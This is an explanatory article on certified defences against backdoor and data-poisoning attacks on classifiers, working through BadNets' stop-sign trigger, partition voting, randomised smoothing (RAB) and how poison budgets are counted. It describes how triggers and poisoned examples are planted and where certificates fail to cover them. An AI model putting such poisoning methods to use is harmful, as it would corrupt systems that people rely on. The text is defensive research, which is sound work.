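# Certified robustness against backdoor attacks: accuracy cost and scalability

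## Backdoors, poisoned data and what a certificate is

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to a machine-learning model's training data. The trained model behaves normally unless the trigger appears in its input, in which case it gives the output the attacker wanted. Researchers evaluate most defences by running known attacks against them and reporting how many fail. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no attack within a stated size could have changed the model's answer. Certification lowers accuracy and adds computing time, and the attacks it covers are often small, so the value of a certified defence depends on exactly what its proof establishes.

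### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example of a backdoor attack, a traffic-sign classifier that a yellow sticker can fool. The network finds signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The attacker copies some of the stop-sign images in the 8,612-image dataset, draws a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and relabels the copies "speed limit". The attacker then adds these poisoned examples to the training set, without changing the network's design. The yellow square is called the trigger.

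During training, a network learns whatever helps it predict the labels, and only the square distinguishes a stop sign labelled "stop" from one labelled "speed limit". Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, was 90.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

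Standard tests would have found little wrong with this network. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for a network that the same team trained without a backdoor. The test photographs contain no yellow squares, so they never trigger the rule that the attacker planted. The results for individual classes do show some sign of the backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 82.9%, against 88.3% for the other network, while accuracy on warning signs was slightly higher. But a five-point gap in one class could have many causes other than an attack, and a buyer with no backdoor-free network for comparison would not see the gap.

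In this scenario the attacker is a contractor who trains the model for the victim and could also tamper with the training settings. Most certified defences assume a weaker attacker, who controls part of the training data while the victim trains the model. Anyone who trains on data from the open web is in that victim's position.

Stickers can also fool a classifier that nobody has poisoned. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) is the best-known demonstration. Its black and white stickers made a sign classifier misread a real stop sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates against 12 models using patterns of near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In these attacks, called evasion, the attacker changes only the test input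 and has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has. A backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and relies on training to make it work, so the pattern can be as plain as a Post-it. The yellow square that Gu and colleagues used had little effect on an honestly trained network, which recognised 81.3% of the stop signs with the square and 87.8% without it.

The opposite case is poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker corrupts the training data and leaves the test inputs alone. Often the aim is to make the model less accurate. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that another such attack greatly reduced the accuracy of sign classifiers,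 though it stops working once the training data includes some clean images. Ordinary performance metrics usually reveal damage on this scale, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by the American standards agency NIST (2025).

A stealthier kind of poisoning targets a few chosen inputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system interprets a particular digit spoken by a particular person. This attack also needs no trigger, because the attacker chooses the victim input in advance and never has to alter it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test input. This complicates any proof, which may cover changes to the training data, the test input or both, so certificates come in different forms.

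### Why testing was not enough

Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to evade the obvious defence, which is to filter unusual examples out of the training data. The attacks raised error to 24% even with the filters switched on. The same filters stopped older attacks that were designed without defences in mind, so testing against only those would have made the filters look effective.

Defences against backdoors have fared much the same. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that one attack did significantly better against each of four representative defences when it was adapted to that defence. It concludes that most existing defences are potentially evadable. One family of defences relies on the fact that poisoned and clean examples tend to form separate clusters in a model's internal representations, and the newest of these defences had reported nearly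 perfect detection. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that suppress this separation, and the defences failed against them.

The testing habits behind this persist. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knows how the defence works. More than 73% of the evaluations used MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes. When the team re-ran a selection of defences on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, all but one either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy.

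In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) called the prospect a "cat-and-mouse game" and gave it as their reason for wanting proofs. Within its stated limits, a proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified defences fully share the other weakness that Abad and colleagues found, the small datasets.

### The terms, and ten traffic signs

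A certificate is a proof, for one test input, that the model's prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. The poison budget is the amount of change to the training data that the certificate covers. Some methods measure it by counting poisoned examples, and others by adding up the sizes of the changes. The certified radius of an input is the largest budget for which its certificate holds. An attack that exceeds this radius, even by one poisoned example, may or may not succeed.

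A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. A model that labels every sign a stop sign, whatever its training data, is perfectly robust but misclassifies every other sign. Researchers therefore also report two measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the defended model classifies correctly when nobody attacks. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as that budget.

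Here are ten invented test signs. The budget counts training examples that the attacker inserts or deletes.

| Sign | True class | Model's answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | 14 |
| 2 | stop | stop | 12 |
| 3 | stop | speed limit | 11 |
| 4 | stop | stop | 3 |
| 5 | speed limit | speed limit | 10 |
| 6 | speed limit | speed limit | 7 |
| 7 | speed limit | speed limit | 5 |
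| 8 | warning | warning | 0 |
| 9 | warning | warning | 6 |
| 10 | warning | stop | 2 |

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of the ten signs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least the budget. At budget 0, only the two misclassified signs (3 and 10) are excluded, so certified accuracy is 80%, the same as clean accuracy. At budget 5, signs 4 and 8 also drop out, which leaves 60%. At budget 10, only signs 1, 2 and 5 remain, which leaves 30%. Sign 3 has one of the largest radii in the table but never counts, because its certificate only guarantees that the model would keep getting it wrong. Sign 8 is classified correctly, but there is no proof that it would stay correct after a single example is inserted.

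These percentages are more pessimistic than they look. They are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each test sign, with a different set of poisoned examples for each. A real attacker has to use one poisoned training set for all ten signs, which may well do less harm than the table indicates.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, also report the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%, which in the toy table is 6. They tested their defence on a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. In one configuration it reached 89.20% clean accuracy and certified half of the test images against 20 insertions or deletions, about 0.05% of the training set. Altering an image in place counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the same budget covers only ten altered images. The proof does not cover an attacker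 who adds a few hundred images of stop signs with stickers on them.

### Why voting gives a proof

Most certified defences train many networks, called base models, and combine their predictions by vote, because it is hard to prove anything about how a single large network would have behaved if trained on different data. If a bounded attack can change only a bounded share of the votes, a prediction that wins by a large enough margin cannot change, whatever the poisoned examples contain.

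Suppose 50 base models classify an image of a stop sign, and each poisoned example can affect at most one of them. Thirty-six vote "stop", ten vote "speed limit" and four vote "warning". At worst, one poisoned example turns a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap of 26 by two. After twelve such switches the count is 24 to 22, and "stop" still wins. After thirteen the vote is tied, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Inserting up to twelve poisoned examples therefore cannot change the prediction, whether the trigger is a yellow square or anything else. This guarantee is cautious because it assumes that every base model the attacker reaches will vote as the attacker wants, and real poisoned examples are rarely that effective.

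A defence based on voting must limit how much an attack can change the vote. A partition defence splits the training data into disjoint parts and trains one base model on each, so an inserted example lands in one part and can sway only one vote. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the training data and trains a base model on each copy. A poisoned example reaches every base model, but the noise partly masks it, so a small enough change to the data can shift the odds of each vote only slightly. In both cases, the margin of the vote determines the certified radius.

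### 2020

These ideas arrived within about five months. In February 2020 Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, added noise to the training labels. Earlier guarantees against poisoning covered average accuracy over a whole population of test inputs, so an attacker could still change the prediction for a particular input. Rosenfeld and colleagues presented theirs as the first certificate of any kind against data poisoning for individual predictions, though it covered only attackers who change labels. For linear classifiers they could calculate a bound on the vote directly instead of training thousands of models. They proposed adding noise to the training inputs as well, for instance against backdoors, only in a later revision that came out after the first partition defence.

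Wang and colleagues had already tried to certify robustness against backdoors in February, by adding noise to the training images, the labels and the test image together. Their training set had only 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7. They trained 10,000 base models, each on a noisy copy of that set, and certified 36% of test images as correct against an attacker who changes at most two pixels or labels in total. They concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

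In March, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) followed with *RAB*, a fuller noise-based method tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. They too described their work as the first certification against backdoors. The two teams were a month apart, and it matters little which has the better claim.

The first partition defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, appeared in June. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10. Much of the increase from Wang and colleagues' two pixels to 500 whole images was a real advance, but the two budgets measure different things. Wang and colleagues' two pixels could fall anywhere, including in the test image, whereas Levine and Feizi's certificate covers only changes to the training data.

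*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that a partition defence can still protect against backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. That is a fair assumption for the yellow square, since a network trained on clean data still recognised many of the stop signs that carried it. The assumption would fail for the black and white stickers of 2017, which fooled a model that nobody had poisoned.

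## Stating what the certificate must guarantee

Researchers use "certified against backdoors" for two different guarantees, and only one of them rules out the 2017 attack that used black and white stickers.

Let D be the clean training dataset, D′ the same dataset after the attacker has tampered with it, and x + t the input x with the trigger added. Let f(D, x) be the class that a model gives to x after training on D. The function f covers the whole procedure from raw data to answer, including the training code, its settings and any vote among base models. It must be deterministic, so in most methods the defender fixes the random seeds.

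### Two guarantees with one name

A data-only certificate keeps the triggered input the same on both sides and lets only the training data vary:

f(D′, x + t) = f(D, x + t), for every D′ within the poison budget.

Weber and colleagues set themselves this goal, although their reference dataset D omits the trigger patterns and keeps the false labels. They argue that an attacker gains nothing from poison that cannot change the prediction. A partition defence gives the same guarantee if the defender computes the certificate for the triggered image.

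A joint certificate lets the test input vary as well:

f(D′, x + t) = f(D, x), for every D′ within the poison budget and every t within a trigger budget.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, reserve the word "backdoor" for this version. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same definition and states that several earlier definitions of backdoor robustness do not cover an attacker who changes both the training data and the input.

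The data-only and joint certificates can give opposite results for the same input. Suppose that 50 base models, all trained on clean data, classify a stop sign with the black and white stickers on it. Forty vote "speed limit", eight vote "stop" and two vote "warning". Even if fifteen inserted examples each switch a vote from "speed limit" to "stop", "speed limit" still wins by 25 to 23. The data-only certificate therefore holds with a radius of 15, but it guarantees that the car will misread the sign. The joint certificate fails even at a poison budget of zero, because the stickers change the answer without any poison.

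The data-only formula implies the joint one if we add the assumption that partition defences already needed against backdoors, f(D, x + t) = f(D, x). Then f(D′, x + t) equals f(D, x + t), which equals f(D, x). A joint certificate also proves this assumption. *PECAN*, a later paper by the same team (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), notes that a joint certificate with no poison is a certificate against evasion.

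How safe the assumption is depends heavily on the data. Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which gives data-only certificates, against an attack on malware detection. The attacker altered three of the 2,351 features in harmless programs making up 0.1% of the training set, so that the model would associate those values with harmless software, and then gave malware the same values. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 67.16% of the malware. With the partition defence, 33.91% of the triggered malware was still classified as harmless, with a certificate large enough to cover all of the poison. If those certificates are sound, an ensemble trained on clean data would also have classified these files as harmless, so altering the three features was enough to evade detection without poisoning the training data.

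The corresponding figure was 6.21% for an 8-by-8-pixel patch on two classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.46% for smaller patches on handwritten digits. A defender who relies on the assumption can test it by adding likely triggers to the inputs of a model known to be clean. But this only tests known triggers, and certificates were supposed to replace that kind of evidence.

A joint certificate avoids this but requires a second budget, for the trigger. *BagFlip* limits how many features the attacker may change anywhere in the input, so it covers a patch that moves from image to image if the patch is small enough. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that such limits do not cover physical triggers or "semantic" triggers, which are ordinary features of the scene. The defender also cannot keep raising the limit. A horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" is a small change that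 should change the answer, and a model certified to ignore it would be wrong.

### Counting the poison

Papers measure the poison budget in at least six units, and the same attack can total 9 in one unit and 1,009 in another. In one example, the training set has 50,000 greyscale images, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker picks 100 stop signs, turns a black 3-by-3-pixel square white in the same corner of each, and relabels all 100 "speed limit". At test time, the attacker adds the same white square to one more sign.

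| Unit | Size of the attack | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | 200 | nothing in the training data |
| Modified examples, with a limit on the changes in each | 100 examples, 10 changes each | nothing |
| Pixels and labels in total, test image included | 1,009 | nothing |
| Label flips | 100 | the white squares |
| Total size of the pixel changes | 30 | the false labels |
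| Pixel positions | 9 | the false labels |

The count is 200 because Levine and Feizi's rule counts an altered image twice, as one deletion and one insertion. If the attacker had added 100 poisoned copies and left the originals alone, as in the yellow-square attack, the count would be 100. The doubling also affects percentages. *PECAN* plots its results against the share of modified examples, which is 0.2% here, but the certified radius has to reach 200 insertions and deletions, or 0.4% of the training set.

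*BagFlip* counts modified examples and caps the number of changes within each one. This attack changes nine pixels and the label in each poisoned example, so the cap must be at least ten. A certificate that allows only one change per example does not cover the attack, even if it allows thousands of modified examples. Wang and colleagues (2020) set no cap per example and count all changes together, which here means 900 training pixels, 100 labels and nine pixels in the test image.

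Certificates against label flips tend to cover more changes to the training set because they assume a weaker attacker. On the German traffic sign dataset, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 176 label flips, compared with 20 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, they certified half against more than 300 flips, compared with nine insertions or deletions. If the attacker can change only labels, the images can be trusted, and every base model can learn from all of them without their labels. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attack that alters the training images, even by adding a single white square.

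Weber and colleagues treat the pixel changes across the whole training set as one long vector. They square every change, add up the squares and take the square root, which gives √(100 × 9 × 1²) = 30. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 instead of 1, the total falls to 3, though the number of poisoned images stays at 100. Doubling the number of poisoned images, with each pixel still changed by 1, raises the total only from 30 to about 42.

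The smallest figure in the table comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, who split up the features instead of the examples. A fixed square covers the same nine pixel positions whether the attacker poisons a hundred images or all 50,000. If the square moved from image to image, the count could grow to include most of the image. *PECAN* adds that this method does not cover changed labels or inserted examples, so the example attack falls outside it anyway.

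These conversions do not provide a ranking. A defender has to start from what the attacker can do and choose a unit that describes all of it, because if the unit leaves out any part of an attack, the certificate does not cover that attack, however small it is.

### Starting from data that may already be poisoned

Both formulas compare D′ with a clean dataset D, which the defender does not have, so the defender computes the certificate from D′. *BagFlip* explains that this works because if at most r changes turn D into D′, then at most r changes turn D′ back into D. A certificate around D′ with radius r therefore includes the clean dataset. The same reasoning applies to the test input, because the distance between the clean x and x + t is the same in both directions.

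The direction of the change matters when a method treats insertions and deletions separately, as the 2026 work on differential privacy does to get stronger guarantees. If the attacker inserted 100 examples, deleting them recovers the clean data. The defender therefore needs a certificate against deletions from the dataset they have, even though the attacker only inserted examples.

The certificate also applies only if the attacker inserted no more examples than the certified radius, which the defender cannot check by looking at the data. In the earlier stop sign example, 36 base models voted "stop", ten "speed limit" and four "warning". If the attacker inserts 36 examples and each one turns a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, the defender sees 46 votes for "speed limit" and four for "warning", and computes a radius of 20 for the wrong answer. The proof is still valid, because it guarantees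 only that the clean ensemble would also have said "speed limit" if the attacker had inserted at most 20 examples, and here the attacker inserted 36. The defender therefore needs other evidence to set an upper limit on the poison, such as records of how many images each contributor supplied.

Smaller attacks can still reduce the radius. After ten such insertions, the correct answer, "stop", still leads 26 to 20, but the radius has dropped from 12 to 2. Benchmarks usually compute radii on clean training data, so a defender under attack should expect smaller ones. *PECAN* warns that attackers might try to shrink radii on purpose, so that a system that answers only with a certificate refuses too often to be useful.

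Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) state the guarantee for the data-only case in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*. When all the conditions hold, the poisoned model classifies a triggered input correctly if the clean model would have done so.

### One input, a whole test set, or an average

The guarantees above are pointwise, meaning that each concerns a single input, so they can understate the robustness of a whole test set. Suppose three base models classify three stop signs by majority vote, and each model gets a different sign wrong. The vote on each sign is two to one for "stop", so a single poisoned example could overturn any of them, and the pointwise certified accuracy at a budget of one is zero. But the example is in the training data of only one base model. The vote stays two to one for "stop" on the sign that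 model already got wrong, so at least one of the three answers remains correct whatever the attacker does.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes guarantees of this kind for larger ensembles by solving an optimisation problem for the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. The resulting certificate gives the number of predictions that survive but does not identify them. That may be enough for a service that filters millions of images, but it is little help to the driver approaching one particular sign. A collective certificate for clean test images also does not cover triggered ones, so the defender would have to compute it again for those.

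An older type of guarantee concerns average performance. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt et al., 2017) bounds the average test loss that an attacker could cause by adding training examples when the defender removes outliers and then fits a model to the remaining data. The bound is approximate and relies on having enough data for training error and test error to stay close, and on unusual clean examples having little influence on the model. As Levine and Feizi note, such guarantees also assume that the test data resemble the clean training data.

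Average performance is a poor guide to whether a network has a backdoor. The yellow-square backdoor barely changed the network's average accuracy, so even a tight bound on average loss over ordinary photographs would not have ruled it out.

### Attackers outside every certificate

All of these proofs assume that the defender runs f and that the attacker can change only the data that goes into it. Vassilev's presentation of NIST's attack taxonomy lists several attacker capabilities, including control over the training set, the model, and the source code. A poison budget describes only control over the training set.

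An attacker with access to the training code does not need to poison the dataset. The attack in *Blind Backdoors* changes the code that computes the training loss, so it uses none of the poison budget. The certificate still holds for the training procedure that the defender meant to run, but a different procedure produced the model.

Much the same applies to an attacker who supplies finished weights, like the contractor in the yellow-square attack. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites proofs that an attacker can plant backdoors that are undetectable from the released weights, so inspecting the weights is not a general remedy. Certified detectors exist, such as the one in *CBD* (Xiang et al., 2023), but their guarantees apply only to triggers within certain limits.

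Pretrained components are the easiest of the three to overlook, because they can make a certificate look much better. Liu and colleagues used an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of features, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet. They trained 1,000 base models on random samples of 5,000 labelled images. Clean accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 55.9% for deep networks trained from scratch, and the average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 5 to about 70 examples.

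Those 70 examples are all among the 5,000 labelled images. The team assumed that the encoder was clean and left attacks on it out of scope, so the certificate doesn't cover any change to the 400 million pairs. Yet those pairs come from the public internet, where an outside attacker could most easily plant poisoned data. Every base model also uses the same encoder, so a backdoor in it could change all 1,000 votes at once.

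### Questions to settle before choosing a method

1. Where do the training code, the starting weights and any encoder come from? If an outsider supplied one of them, the defender has to secure it by other means or train it again under the same certificate.
2. Could the trigger fool a model trained on clean data? Unless there is a good reason to think not, the defender needs a joint certificate, and a trigger budget at least as large as the trigger.
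3. Can the attacker insert examples, edit existing ones, or only change labels? A site that accepts uploads mainly has to worry about insertions, while a firm that buys labels for its own photographs may need to cover only flips.
4. How many examples could the attacker control? The largest contributor's share of the data is a reasonable starting point, if one person cannot easily open many accounts.
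5. Is one wrong answer a disaster, or does the harm depend on the error rate? Pointwise certificates suit a braking system, and collective ones may suit bulk filtering.
6. May the proof itself fail occasionally? Methods that estimate votes by random sampling have a small chance of stating too large a radius, which Liu and colleagues set at one in a thousand.
7. What happens to an input without a large enough certificate? Someone has to decide in advance whether the system answers anyway, refuses, or passes the case to a person.

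## Adding noise to the training data and choosing how much

Randomised smoothing suits cases where the attacker can make only faint edits to training images, such as brightening one pixel in each. RAB, a method from Weber and colleagues, gives a data-only certificate against such an attacker by adding enough random noise to hide the edits. It measures the poison budget as the total size of the pixel changes, and more noise can hide larger changes. But the noise also obscures the images the models learn from, so the defender has to choose the amount carefully.

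### RAB step by step

The noise level is σ, the standard deviation of the noise on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

1. The defender makes N copies of the training set. In each copy, every pixel of every image gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The labels stay as they are.
2. The defender trains one base model on each copy.
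3. The defender computes a hash of each trained model's file, a long number that changes if any part of the file changes. The hash seeds a random number generator, which produces one noise image for that model, also with standard deviation σ. The defender stores this noise image with the model.
4. When a test image arrives, the defender adds each model's stored noise to it and collects the N votes.
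5. The N models are only a sample of all the models that this procedure could have produced. From the vote counts, the defender therefore calculates a cautious lower bound p_A on the winning class's true share of the vote, and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share. Weber and colleagues set the error rate for these bounds at one in a thousand.
6. If p_A is larger than p_B, a formula turns the two numbers into a certified radius. If the radius is too small for the attack that the defender wants to cover, the system abstains.

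The third step is needed because the base models were trained only on noisy images and do badly on a test image without noise. Drawing fresh noise for every vote would fix this but would weaken the bound. Noise that depends only on the model's file is a fixed part of that model, so it does not count as random in the proof. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at small radii was about 20% without this noise and about 80% with it.

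### Why the noise gives a proof

The proof uses statistical hypothesis testing, which can be described as a guessing game. A referee takes either the poisoned training set or the same set with the trigger patterns removed, adds noise, and gives the result to a player, who must guess which set it was. If the patterns are small compared with the noise, no player can do much better than chance. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the best possible strategy, and therefore the limit on how well any player can do.

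One way to play is to train a model on the noisy data, show it a stop sign with the trigger on it, and guess "poisoned" if the model answers "speed limit". If 90% of models trained on the noisy poisoned data gave this answer, but only 20% of models trained on the noisy data without the patterns did, the player would usually guess right. If the patterns are so faint that even the best strategy guesses right less often than this, the two percentages must be closer together. Removing the patterns can therefore shift the vote only by a limited amount, whatever the training algorithm.

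With Gaussian noise, the limit depends only on the total size of the changes divided by σ. Call this ratio S. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and let Φ⁻¹ turn a share back into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.16) ≈ −1. Without the patterns, the winner's share would be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − S), and the runner-up's share would be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + S). The winner stays ahead as long as S is less than half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B). Writing δ_i for the change to image i, this gives the bound:

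√(Σ‖δ_i‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.84 and p_B is 0.16, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

When the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r images, the total size is √r times the size of one pattern, so the condition becomes:

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

A radius of 0.5 covers any pattern smaller than 0.1 if the attacker uses 25 images, or smaller than 0.05 if the attacker uses 100.

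Weber and colleagues proved that this bound is tight. For any change that exceeds it, they can construct a classifier that has the same vote shares but gives a different answer after the change. A larger radius from the same votes would therefore require some knowledge of how the models learn. They also derived a bound for uniform noise, which has fixed upper and lower limits, but Gaussian noise gave a larger radius. Uniform noise cannot certify any pixel change larger than its range, because the two noisy datasets could then always be told apart.

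### False labels

RAB's reference dataset keeps the attacker's false labels, so the certificate doesn't rule out errors caused by those labels. In the earlier example of 100 stop signs with white squares, the reference model is trained on the same signs without the squares, still labelled "speed limit". If the false labels alone are enough to make a model misclassify some stop sign, the reference model and the model trained on the attacker's data both misclassify it, and the certificate can hold for the wrong answer.

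In a dataset with thousands of correctly labelled stop signs, 100 false labels may do little harm. The danger is greater in small datasets, where six false labels among 60 images are a tenth of the data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label-flipping attacks remain possible, and expect that covering them too would take substantial extra work. They also describe a certified prediction as the one the model would have made after training on clean data, but this is guaranteed only if the attacker did not change the labels.

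### A ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius, because a finite sample cannot show that the true share is 100%. If the true share were 99.31%, there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance that 1,000 models would all vote the same way. With an error rate of 0.001, the highest lower bound on the share that N models can give is 0.001^(1/N), and the Gaussian bound converts this into the largest radius they can certify.

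| Models, all voting the same way | Lower bound on the true share | Largest possible radius | The same at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 200 | 96.6% | 1.83σ | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 218,000 | 99.997% | 4.00σ | 2.00 |

Going from 1,000 models to 218,000 raises the ceiling by less than two thirds.

The white squares on 100 stop signs had a total size of 30. With 1,000 models at σ = 0.5, the ceiling of 1.23 is too low even for the square on one image, which has size 3. This ceiling covers one black pixel turned white in one image (size 1) but not in two (size 1.41). To reach 30 at this noise level, the defender would need at least 10⁷⁸⁰ models. With 1,000 models, σ would have to be at least 12.2, about twelve times the difference between black and white.

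The ceiling is probably also why certified accuracy in Weber and colleagues' plots falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops suddenly to zero. Their nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the ceiling because they can compute its vote exactly, without sampling.

The ceiling is slightly lower for a defender who wants all the certificates to be right at once. The same base models vote on every test image, so an unlucky set of models could produce many wrong certificates together. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the error rate evenly among the test images. With 1,000 test images, each gets an error rate of one in a million, which lowers the ceiling for 1,000 models at σ = 0.5 from 1.23 to 1.10.

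### What RAB achieved

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small part of each dataset: 0.1% of MNIST (60 digits), 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 photographs) and 1% of ImageNette. The certificates cover only poison in this fine-tuning data.

The experiments used three triggers, each with a size of 0.1: one pixel in the middle of the image, four pixels, and a faint random pattern blended into the whole image. For the single pixel, this size is a tenth of the range from black to white. The blended pattern changes a typical pixel of an MNIST digit by less than one grey level, out of the 256 in an ordinary image file.

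| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Base models | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 92.7–92.9% | 59.4–60.5% | 93.0–94.8% |
| Clean accuracy, RAB | 92.6% | 56.7–56.8% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Certified accuracy where the attack had worked | 23.1–24.1% | 24.1–24.5% | 9.2–15.9% |
| Actual accuracy of RAB on the same inputs | 39.6–41.2% | 42.8–42.9% | 29.9–38.6% |
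| Actual accuracy of the best filter on the same inputs | 56.9–64.3% | 28.0–31.4% | 46.3–54.2% |

The ranges cover the three triggers. RAB lowered clean accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, and mostly by less than 3. However, the undefended networks used for comparison had learned from very little data. An undefended accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 is poor, since ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset easily pass 90%. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much the noise would lower the accuracy of a good model.

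The certified figures are also hard to compare with those of other defences. Weber and colleagues counted only the triggered inputs on which the attack had fooled an undefended model, so that model's accuracy on them is necessarily 0%. Partition defences usually report certified accuracy over the whole test set, which includes many easier images. The different choice of inputs presumably also explains how the test-noise experiment could reach 80% on ImageNette.

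RAB classified roughly 40% of these inputs correctly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but could certify only about 24%. The attack also failed on the other correctly classified inputs, but RAB could not prove that it had to fail. The filters in the last row are three empirical defences that try to remove poisoned examples before training. The best of them did better than RAB on MNIST and ImageNette but worse on CIFAR-10. A defender facing a known attack might therefore prefer a filter, though earlier filters have failed once attackers adapted to them.

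The number of poisoned images matters as much as the size of the trigger. At σ = 0.2, the certified radius can be at most 0.49 with the 1,000 CIFAR-10 models and 0.37 with the 200 ImageNette models. For a trigger of size 0.1, a certificate can then cover at most 24 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNette. Weber and colleagues are not entirely consistent in how they account for this number. Their algorithm divides the radius by √r, where r is the number of poisoned images, before comparing it with the size of one trigger, but their definition of certified accuracy uses the whole-dataset formula, which omits this division. Anyone reusing their figures would need to know which version produced them.

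### Choosing σ

The radius is σ multiplied by a term that depends on the margin of the vote, and more noise usually reduces the margin. With two classes, a σ of 0.5, and a certified share of 90% for the winning class, the radius is 0.64. Doubling σ to 1 increases the radius only if the winning class's certified share stays above 74%, and below that the defender loses both accuracy and radius.

Weber and colleagues found that stronger noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. In a supplementary experiment on ImageNet images, with a one-pixel trigger of size 1 in the training data, clean accuracy fell from 75.4% to 63.5% when σ rose from 0.5 to 1. Certified accuracy fell from 52.5% to 37.3% at a radius of 0.05 but rose slightly, from 19.7% to 21.0%, at a radius of 0.5.

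With a four-pixel trigger, the extra noise reduced certified accuracy even at the larger radius of 0.5, from 23.0% to 15.4%. The share of predictions with a certificate, whether right or wrong, rose from 27.3% to 40.1%. The noisier models gave more stable answers but fewer correct ones, so a defender who tunes σ only on the number of certificates could end up with a worse system.

The team also trained the models in this experiment with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence a model. They hoped this would make the vote steadier and so increase certified accuracy, but saw no significant improvement.

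A defender can choose the noise level σ based on the size of the attack they want to withstand. With 1,000 models, σ must be more than the attack's total size divided by 2.46, and in practice larger still, because real votes are rarely unanimous. The defender can train about ten models at that noise level to check whether they can still classify at all before paying to train the other 990.

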